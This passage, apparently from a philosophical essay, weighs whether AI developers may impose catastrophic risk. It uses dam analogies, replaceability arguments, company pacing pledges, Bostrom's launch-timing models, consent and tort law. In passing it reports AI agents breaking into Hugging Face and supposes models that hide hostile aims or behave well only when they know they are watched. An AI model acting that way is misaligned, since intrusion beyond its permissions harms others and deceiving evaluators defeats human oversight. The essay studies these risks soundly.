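| The company's dam is only slightly safer (1.8 in 100) | 89.8% |
| A rival that stays in the race builds hastily, at 3 in 100 | 66.3% |
| The rival had only an 80% chance of building in the first place | 62.1% |

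The third and fourth changes deserve particular attention from anyone who finds replaceability convincing. A company that enters a race may speed it up. A rival that has announced a dam may never build it, because investors may lose interest or a government may refuse permission. Both become less likely once a respectable firm is building the same thing.

The sum also leaves out any influence the company has on rivals that stay. If both firms build, the total risk is below 2 in 100 only if the company's example leads the rival to cut its risk by nearly half, to about 1.01 in 100. Influence matters more in a crowded industry. With five rivals, each building at 2 in 100, the valley's risk without the company is 9.6 in 100. The company then lowers the total if it can get each rival below about 1.8 in 100, even if it displaces none of them. It might do this by sharing its designs or helping to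 write the safety rules.

### Is a lower risk enough?

Suppose the company has a 60% chance of displacing its single rival. By entering, it lowers each villager's risk from 2 in 100 to about 1.8 in 100. On Unruh's view, the constraint on doing harm then has no special force, just as it has none when a dam replaces worse natural floods. But if the baseline includes what Hans would have done, Franz didn't raise his victim's risk either. Unruh's condition must not excuse Franz, and the obvious way to prevent that is to leave other people's planned wrongs out of the baseline. Barry and Cullity do this when they refuse to give a boater credit for keeping his neighbour Ned off the river.

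Leaving them out altogether seems too strict. If the rival were certain to build, and certain to withdraw once the company started, the villagers might beg the company to go ahead. Their consent would justify building, as a dying patient's consent justifies a dangerous operation. They would consent because the rival's plan is real, so the plan can't be irrelevant. Franz can't claim anything similar, because his victim has no reason to prefer him to Hans, and because Franz intends to hurt him. AI developers, though, endanger billions of people, and nobody has asked those people for their consent.

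The objection to joining in is much stronger when the killing is likely. Suppose the rival's dam has a 90% chance of bursting and the company's has a 60% chance. If both build, the risk is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 96%. Entry then lowers the expected death toll as long as the company has more than a 16.7% chance of displacing the rival. This condition is much easier to meet than in the original case, because the valley is already so likely to flood that a second dam adds little risk. But the company would probably drown 1,000 people, and someone who believes in a constraint on killing will say that it may not do this merely because the rival would be even more likely to. A consequentialist will reply, correctly, that the villagers would rather have a 40% chance of living than a 10% chance.

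An AI developer's position therefore depends partly on how dangerous its own system is. If the chance of disaster is tiny and well below its rivals', the developer resembles a careful builder whom the villagers might welcome. If the chance is large, the developer is arguing that it should build a system that will probably kill everyone because a rival's system would be slightly more likely to.

### Anthropic's case for taking part

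Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defends its existence with this kind of argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI would forgo its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic chose what he calls a middle way, which was to build carefully, succeed commercially, and get companies to compete on safety.

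In a sequel published that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei explains that the founders hoped to lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". That comparison is the right measure of the difference a company makes, but it fails as a test of whether someone does harm, as the case of Franz illustrates. Amodei also rejects comparing AI to a roll of dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on how developers train, test and restrain their models. He would presumably reject a comparison to a dam with a set 1 in 100 risk for the same reason. But the company's choices still leave it with some risk, and the calculation needs only the size of that risk.

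Amodei's argument relies more on influencing other companies than on displacing them. He denies that the plan is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt Anthropic's published safety methods, and its reports on risk give the public better information. Its responsible practices also help it recruit. When a candidate accepts a job because of one, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that after a few such conversations those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In terms of the dams, he expects to lower the risk from all the rivals at once, so this version of the argument needs the smallest effect on each.

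The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice they don't much care about, which would mislead the other companies. His main objection is that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as toward safety, and that safety standards at the leading companies are still badly inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field, and that a company can have some of the same influence without leading. If so, Anthropic needs a further reason to lead, because the good it does by leading has to be compared with the good it could do from second place, as well as with what would happen if it didn't exist.

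Outsiders can't easily check the net effect, and the company has a financial interest in the answer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the sale raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. That is some evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company can still overestimate its influence, and with a threshold near 50%, a modest overestimate is enough to reverse the conclusion.

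### Would the others go on?

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition relies on replaceability. If a rival is close behind, it will soon build what Anthropic doesn't, so a pause would achieve little. But if the rival adopts the same policy, neither company will pause when the two are level, even though both might have paused if each could have relied on the other to do so. Each company's claim that the other would continue is then true because of the policies themselves.

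Economists call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that everyone stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said after the breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

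The usual solution is an enforceable agreement. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, thezvi noted the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

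The letter weakens the premise that others would build it anyway, because many of those others signed it. But it called for the means to slow down if that became necessary, and did not commit anyone to slowing down. A company can sign in good faith and keep building until those means exist.

Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

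Both sides can find support in the response. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. This fits Amodei's theory of influence, in which one company's sacrifice leads its main rival to match it. But thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their trade secrets. Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

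Alberto also thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate frontier AI and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, neither company is much like Franz, whose colleague could do the same thing at the same moment. If one company withdrew, the other would lose its closest competitor, which might well slow development. A Chinese company would take longer to replace the company that withdrew than people who make this argument usually assume. That could still happen eventually, and the delay would help only if people used the time well.

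On 30 November, Anthropic tried to slow down slightly on its own. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January to improve its safeguards, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with them by then. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on later ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

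Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, which is longer than the 14 days. One explanation for the difference is that a company loses less by waiting when its competitors have to wait too. The same article quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who thinks that slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. If the ban worked, replaceability would no longer be a consideration, at least within the United States.

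Amodei opposes a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. He might think it infeasible because others would build AI anyway. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei's answer would help show how much his argument depends on replaceability. Someone who builds AI only because others would should welcome such a pause, so anyone who still opposed it would have to defend building AI on its merits. thezvi also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that it could not build AI safely, and without one, its promise to stop is hard to rely on.

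### One employee's share

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

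Replaceability looks like a better argument for an employee than for a company. When a company enters a market, its rivals may stay, but an engineer who takes a vacancy usually keeps someone else out of it. Suppose a careful engineer would reduce the risk from the company's new dam to 1 in 100, and whoever would otherwise have the job would reduce it only to 1.1 in 100. If the dam will be built in any case, she prevents one expected death by accepting the job.

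But companies mostly hire engineers to get things built. Suppose the project has a 90% chance of completion with her and an 80% chance with her replacement. The expected toll is 9 deaths if she takes the job (0.9 × 10) and 8.8 if she doesn't (0.8 × 11), because her skill adds slightly more expected deaths than her caution prevents. At an AI company, this is a reason to distinguish jobs that make models more powerful from those that test or restrain them. The distinction isn't sharp, since a model that behaves reliably is also easier to sell.

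She must also apply the replaceability argument to the good she does, not only to the harm. If anyone could do her job equally well, her work adds no danger, but she isn't making the company safer either. If she stays because her judgement is unusually good, she should ask whether her technical work is unusually good too. She could be easy to replace as a programmer but not as a voice for caution, though if she wants to keep a well-paid job, she has a motive to believe this whether or not it is true.

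What she does can matter morally even if it doesn't change the outcome. Franz could not excuse himself by pointing to Hans, and an engineer who knowingly builds something likely to kill people cannot excuse herself by pointing to other applicants who would build it. Most employees are further from the harm than Franz was. They contribute one component, expect the system to be safe, and may have good evidence for that. They deserve less blame if they honestly believe the work lowers the total danger and have seriously considered the reasons to think otherwise.

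People outside the companies face a weaker form of the question. In 2023 notes titled *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, the designer Andy Matuschak wondered whether designing tools that use language models, or even talking publicly about the models' potential, would worsen the problem enough that he ought to stop. He thought stopping might mean more or less giving up his career. His work could contribute to a disaster only through the decisions of many other people, so it seems harder to show that he is obliged to make that sacrifice than to show that an engineer who trains the models is.

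An employee who can achieve little by resigning may achieve more by acting with others. A company can replace one engineer in a few months, but not a thousand at once. "Pacing the Frontier" listed 1,134 signatories on the day of its release, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted that day by akrolsmir (2026). Almost a quarter withheld their names, which suggests that some thought even signing was risky. Amodei's account of recruitment also implies that candidates who refuse a job and tell the company why can affect more than the vacancy.

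An employee who has concluded that no company can control the next model is in a different position from the careful engineer. If her company's model is about as dangerous as a rival's, c/r is close to 1, and the company's entry lowers the risk only if it is almost certain to displace the rival. She could still have a reason to stay, for example to report a danger that managers want to ignore or to refuse to restart a test. Barry's distinction between people who support a harmful policy and people who struggle against it would then count in her favour, but only while she was actually struggling against it.

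## Existing deaths as a reason to accept a new risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) disputes that everyone would be safer if nobody built superintelligence, a claim that a developer appealing to replaceability can accept. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure the sick and restore the old to youthful health. Refusing to build it would leave an existing hazard in place. His argument resembles the case for a dam that creates a flood risk but prevents worse natural floods, except that the hazard he wants to remove eventually kills everyone.

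### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. If the patient refuses the operation, he will probably live for several more months while his daily risk of dying slowly rises. The operation could kill him, but if it works he will have many more years in better health. Whether he should accept depends on how long he would otherwise live, how much he would gain, and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

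Suppose launching a superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, roughly 73. He supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

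Launching gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. So launching raises life expectancy as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit is this high because success would add so many years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third.

The general formula also accounts for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and q₀ be a person's yearly risk of death and the quality of a year of life before the launch, and let m₁ and q₁ be their values after a successful launch. Launching immediately is better than never launching if x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀). If quality stays the same, the limits are the same as before, because life expectancy at a constant risk m is 1/m. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit for a 20-year gain would rise from one third to two thirds.

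These limits are break-even points. In reply to readers, Bostrom has said it would be very misleading to conclude from the simple model that a 97% risk is acceptable, since the model ignores so much. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's tables list these limits under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

### How long to wait

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's second model, the chance of disaster starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it by a fraction g every year. After t years it is P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). But people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. Someone's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are

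E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁.

The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when P(t) has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). After that, waiting longer loses more expected years to ordinary deaths than it gains through safety. If the risk is already below that level, launching immediately gives the highest E(t).

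For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay if later years count 3% less per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 7.8 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |

Waiting gains little when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. In the second row, launching is the best choice under the model even though it still has a 32% chance of killing everyone, or about 2.5 billion expected deaths.

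The last column shows the effect of discounting, which means giving a year of life less weight the further off it is. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 undiscounted years, and one of 1,400 is worth only about 33. The limit for launching now rather than never then drops from 97% to 44%. In the first row, discounting turns an immediate launch into a wait of 29 years, so the advice depends heavily on the discount rate, which people disagree about. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead favor an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants that life sooner.

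Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Adding this preference to the model supports more caution, though he finds that very long delays are still seldom optimal.

Bostrom's later models assume that safety research goes fastest once there is a finished system to study. In these models, the best policy is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A breakthrough against ageing that did not need superintelligence would favour a much longer wait. If it were about to cut the death rate from ageing by 90%, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than in 10 years at today's rate. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such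 a breakthrough is, although his case for urgency depends on there being no other cure.

He is more worried about pauses in practice than in his models. A badly timed or badly enforced pause might move the work to military programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

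### Who gains and who loses

An average of 40 years hides large differences. For someone with L years left who would gain 20 more if the launch succeeded, the launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 20/(L + 20).

| Years left without superintelligence | Limit if success adds 20 years | Limit if success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 99% |
| 20 | 50% | 99% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
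| 60 | 25% | 96% |

Age makes almost no difference to the limit on acceptable risk if success gives everyone 1,400 years. But if success adds only 20 years, the old and the young have opposed interests over a wide range of risks. At a risk of 40%, for example, adding 20 years means that launching raises the life expectancy of someone with 8 years left to 16.8 years and lowers that of someone with 60 years left to 48 years.

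In a population divided equally between these two groups, a 35% risk would raise average life expectancy by about a year, because the old would gain 10.2 years each and the young would lose 8. A planner who looks only at the average would launch. The young could object that nobody may risk killing them to lengthen other people's lives, just as the villagers below a dam could object if its electricity powered a hospital in another valley.

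Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and can't wait as long. A policy that gave priority to the worst off would therefore favour haste. One objection is that the young have the stronger claim, because a person of seventy has already had a full life. Bostrom answers that a life seems complete at seventy mainly because illness and loneliness so often follow, which a successful launch would change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds were unwilling to give up more than one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

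The argument from priority for the worst off assumes that they would get the treatment. Suppose instead that only one person in 100 received it. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40), and the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 25%. At a risk of 20%, launching would still raise average life expectancy, but the other 99 people would face that risk without getting the treatment. Bostrom leaves the question of who would benefit most outside the scope of his paper.

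### What people want besides more years

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model counts people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and would not accept a large risk of human extinction in exchange for a longer life. Bostrom's paper does discuss people who care about others. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this argument covers only people who are already alive.

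In his replies to readers, Bostrom agreed that existing people have wider preferences, including that the world should not end. He said these belong in an analysis he had left for later, on how to minimise the risk of extinction. He also said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and so worth working out separately. This is a normal way to do philosophy, but someone deciding whether to launch needs the other parts too, and Häggström fears that policymakers will follow the paper literally.

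Even a modest concern for later generations would delay the recommended launch considerably. In the second row of the timing table, the launch happens after 8.8 years, when people's life expectancy is 774 years and the risk of extinction is 32%. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for people not yet born, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%. Someone who counted every unlived life as a death would wait far longer.

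The paper also sets aside the possible moral status of AI systems, and it doesn't consider outcomes that would be worse for people than dying. If a failed launch left people alive but enslaved, the harm could exceed the 40 years that the model subtracts.

### Do killing and letting die weigh the same?

In the model, a year of life lost because a superintelligence killed someone counts exactly as much as a year lost to cancer. A consequentialist would assume this, but the assumption settles the dispute over the two dams without argument. To see how much it matters, suppose that a year lost through killing counts k times as much as a year gained. If life expectancy after success is 1,400 years, launching gives each person a 1 − x chance of gaining 1,360 years and an x chance of losing 40. Launching is justified only if (1 − x) × 1,360 > x × k × 40, or x < 1,360/(1,360 + 40k).

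| Weight of a year lost through killing (k) | Limit if success gives 1,400 years | Limit if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 5 | 87% | 9% |
| 25 | 58% | 2% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |

The verdict that a driver may not run over one person to save five suggests a weight above 5, and Hanna's two verdicts about the poisoned tea implied 25. Even at 25, the promise of 1,400 years would justify accepting a more than 50% chance of killing everyone. With a more ordinary gain, the same weight lowers the highest acceptable chance to about 2%. So a defender of constraints who treats them as weights has to argue about how much superintelligence would achieve. A defender who shares Tenenbaum's doubts about multiplying the weight of a killing by its probability would not accept the figures in either column.

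Another test is to keep the model's figures but make the deaths certain. Bostrom notes that the probability of disaster could more generally stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch were sure to kill nine in every ten people, chosen at random, and give each survivor 1,400 years. Before the victims were chosen, everyone's life expectancy would be 140 years instead of 40, so the simple model favours the launch, though most people would call it mass murder.

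When a reader raised a case like this, Bostrom replied that the outcomes would be far more unequal, which some people think matters in itself. He also suggested that killing part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. This distinction is close to the doctrine of doing and allowing. But a company that launches a superintelligence does more than allow progress to continue, because it starts the sequence that may kill people, as OpenAI did when it set its agents to work. So if the distinction is a reason to reject the lottery, it is also a reason to reject the launch.

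A defender of the launch could appeal instead to Unruh's view that the constraint on doing harm has no special force unless an act raises somebody's ex ante risk. Whether a launch does so depends on the period over which risk is measured. If a launch has a 30% chance of disaster, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country sees her chance of dying this year rise from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 30%, while her chance of dying within a century falls from nearly 100% to about 35%. The choice of period did not matter for the dam that replaced natural floods, because both dangers lasted for the same thirty years. She could reasonably care more about the next year, because dying then would mean losing the life she already has.

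The blogger Nicholas Decker defends the risk more boldly in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that everyone is going to die anyway, so extinction only changes when they die. A murderer could make the same argument, since his victim would also have died eventually. The argument also undermines Decker's own case for building AI, because if it hardly matters when people die, they gain little by living longer.

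Decker also thinks that people who believe in constraints can't object without hypocrisy, since they endanger others whenever they drive or spread a cold. He says that once they argue about how much risk is too much, they have accepted consequentialism. This doesn't follow, because the size of a risk matters to Steigleder too, yet he distinguishes attentive driving from uncontrolled risks of mass death without adding up the consequences.

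Decker's last argument is that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since people risk death every day for much smaller pleasures. Häggström expects that most people would think the offer insane, even at a risk of 1%. Neither cites a survey on the question, although asking people would be the obvious step if Decker is right.

### The taxi at the bridge

A surgeon normally has the patient's consent, and Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning it. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision but may still want to know the odds. He said one can work out what a launch would mean for various interests without settling who ought to decide. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it leaves the surgery comparison incomplete, because the surgeon would be a company and the patient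 would be everyone on Earth.

Häggström's earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), begins with a family in a taxi. A drawbridge has started to lift, and the driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and have a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5 model.

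Häggström points out three differences. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model. Far more is at stake with the model, both in the good it might do and in the eight billion lives it might end. And the driver asks for permission. He thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The second is debatable, since greater benefits ought to count in favour of a release. Humanity is still here after OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but that doesn't show that the release was right, just as hurting nobody didn't show that the man with the unloaded pistol was right to pull the trigger.

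The taxi and surgery analogies lead to opposite conclusions because the rewards are so different. Jumping the bridge saves five minutes, while the surgery stands for a gain of centuries. The benefit of a particular model may fall somewhere in between. If its medical uses would add one day to the average person's life, even Bostrom's method would justify at most about a 1 in 14,600 chance of killing everyone (one day out of 40 remaining years), which is still more than 500,000 expected deaths. An argument for launching a superintelligence that cures ageing therefore can't justify an equal risk from every product released along the way.

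### How much risk is tolerable?

The limit on acceptable risk can't be zero. Häggström supposes that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and he would not object to a model with a 1 in 10^30 chance of ending civilisation. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he considers a great many for one product. He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The method can let an extremely unlikely disaster determine every choice.

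The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest risk of extinction they would accept from AI, which he calls their Faust parameter. Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2%. Aaronson would not consider a risk below that a good enough reason to stop AI development, because other things also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström declines to name a figure for himself, saying only that his limit is far below the present risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage.

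Regulators of other dangerous technologies accept much less risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), US aviation rules set a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. The UK nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If Aaronson's 2% risk were spread evenly over twenty years, it would be 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the nuclear regulator's upper limit. AI might offer larger benefits than a power station, but it could also kill everyone, which a nuclear accident would not.

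AI developers mostly don't state their limits in this form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, without saying how likely or severe a harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for lacking an explicit risk tolerance, and recommends stating the maximum risk for each kind of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity. If a company doesn't state its maximum, outsiders can't tell whether it has exceeded that maximum.

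Agreeing on an acceptable limit would not help much unless people also agreed on the size of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what chance of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth, and collects estimates of the actual chance. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus attribute about 3 percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI, and the philosopher Toby Ord attributes about 10. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance below 0.01%. Ord's figure is five times Aaronson's limit, and LeCun's is less than a two-hundredth of it. Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25% in 2023.

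Häggström thinks developers should have to prove that a model's risk is small before they release it, and he doubts that their present tests can do this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might behave well only because it can tell it is being watched. Under that burden of proof, disagreement among experts counts against a release. Bostrom could reply, as Huber did about slow drug approval, that people also die because of delay. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing would still put the heavier burden on the developer.

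### A limit for each release, or for all of them

Aaronson's limit applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to one model at a time, because if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's model. If each release had an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving ten releases and a 49% chance of surviving 35 (0.98^35). To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, each could have only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of killing everyone.

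The risks from the releases may not be independent. Suppose all developers use the same training method, and there is a 2% chance that it gives models hidden hostile aims, in which case the first release kills everyone. The other releases add no danger if the first goes well, so the total risk from all 35 is still 2%. But the danger could depend on how capable a model is. If the first 34 models were too weak to do much damage, their safe release would be poor evidence that a stronger 35th is safe.

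A separate limit for each company would fail in the same way, because the risks would add up as they did with the five rivals' dams. Judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline, can hide this growth. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many developers rely on marginal risk but choose different baselines. A company that compares each model with those already on the market may find a small added risk every time while the total keeps rising. To limit the total, someone would have to track the combined risk from all developers and decide how much each may add.

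### Who could consent for everyone?

Doctors ask each patient for informed consent before an operation and do not operate if the patient refuses. Häggström discusses whether the same rule could apply to engineering projects that affect millions of people, drawing on Sven Ove Hansson and on work about deliberately altering the climate. If everyone had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. If one person in a million objected to a project that affects the whole world, 8,000 people would veto it. The rule would have stopped roads, power stations and air travel, all of which put unwilling people at some risk.

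A universal veto also protects people unequally. Someone who feared a superintelligence could prevent its launch, but someone dying of cancer could not veto the decision to wait. A believer in constraints may partly accept this, because launching risks harming the objector, while waiting only allows harm to the patient. It is harder to accept that one healthy objector could keep a cure from millions of patients if the risk from launching were one in a billion.

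Any weaker rule leaves some people facing a danger they refused. Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent, since individuals can't opt out. Häggström agrees that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't fit, but argues that AI companies still need democratic consent from the public because even a successful launch would transform work and most of society. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

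That would be hard to obtain from existing institutions. The leading companies are American, and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. There is no world electorate, many governments do not represent their citizens, and children, who may have the most years to lose, can't vote. If success would add only 20 years, older voters might approve a risk that was bad for the young. A majority vote is not enough to make that fair, so a fair procedure might need separate majorities among groups whose interests conflict, or a lower maximum risk than the majority would choose for itself.

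Collective consent would still have value. It wouldn't mean that everyone had agreed, but it would give those who refuse a say, and it would leave the decision to people who share the danger instead of a company that also takes the profit. To resemble a patient's consent, it would have to be consent to a stated total risk, estimated by people with no stake in a launch. Voters would also need the option of waiting. Someone who would accept a 10% risk if the only alternative were never to launch might refuse it if ten more years of research could reduce it to 1%. A patient can withdraw consent at any time before an operation, so an old vote would not authorise a launch if the estimated risk had since doubled.

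## How tort law treats those who create a risk

Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongs them. In the United States, it is currently the main law governing the risk that AI developers impose, and no electorate has voted on how much risk they may impose. Tort law distinguishes creating a danger from leaving one in place more sharply than many philosophers who defend the distinction would.

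### Duties to the people below the dams

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law that courts may choose to follow. In 2010, it adopted the part of its third *Restatement of Torts* that covers physical harm (Steenson, 2023). Under § 7, courts presume that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a duty of care (Stapleton, 2009). Under § 37 of the *Restatement (3d.) (Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm)*, people generally have no duty of care for risks they did not create, so there is no general duty to rescue. But under § 39, a person can acquire a duty through earlier conduct that created a risk.

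In Build, the company may build the dam, but it must take reasonable care in choosing the site and design. If it takes every reasonable precaution and the dam still bursts, the company is not negligent, and the survivors would lose a negligence suit.

In Leave, the company owes the villagers no legal duty, so a court would normally dismiss the survivors' claim without asking how cheap the repair was. Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing think Leave is easier to justify than Build, but the law doesn't require the company to justify it at all. There are exceptions, such as the duty of businesses open to the public to protect people lawfully on their land from dangers that others created. If the company ran a campsite below the old dam, it might owe a duty to the campers but not to the villagers next door.

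In Own Dam, the company's earlier conduct created the danger, so it has a duty even though it sold the dam long ago. This is close to Unruh's view that people have special obligations to those they have put at risk. Kamm, in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, likewise thinks that if a child can still be saved, we may demand a greater sacrifice from someone who tried to kill the child than from someone who failed to help.

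Each state makes its own negligence law. Smith (2023) notes that Iowa adopted the *Restatement*'s definition of duty in late 2009, before the Institute had formally adopted the text. Until then, Iowa judges had considered whether the harm was foreseeable when deciding whether a duty existed. The *Restatement* leaves foreseeability to the later question of whether the defendant was careful enough. That makes it harder for a company to end a case early by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Arizona has rejected the *Restatement*'s approach, and a plaintiff there has to prove that a duty exists.

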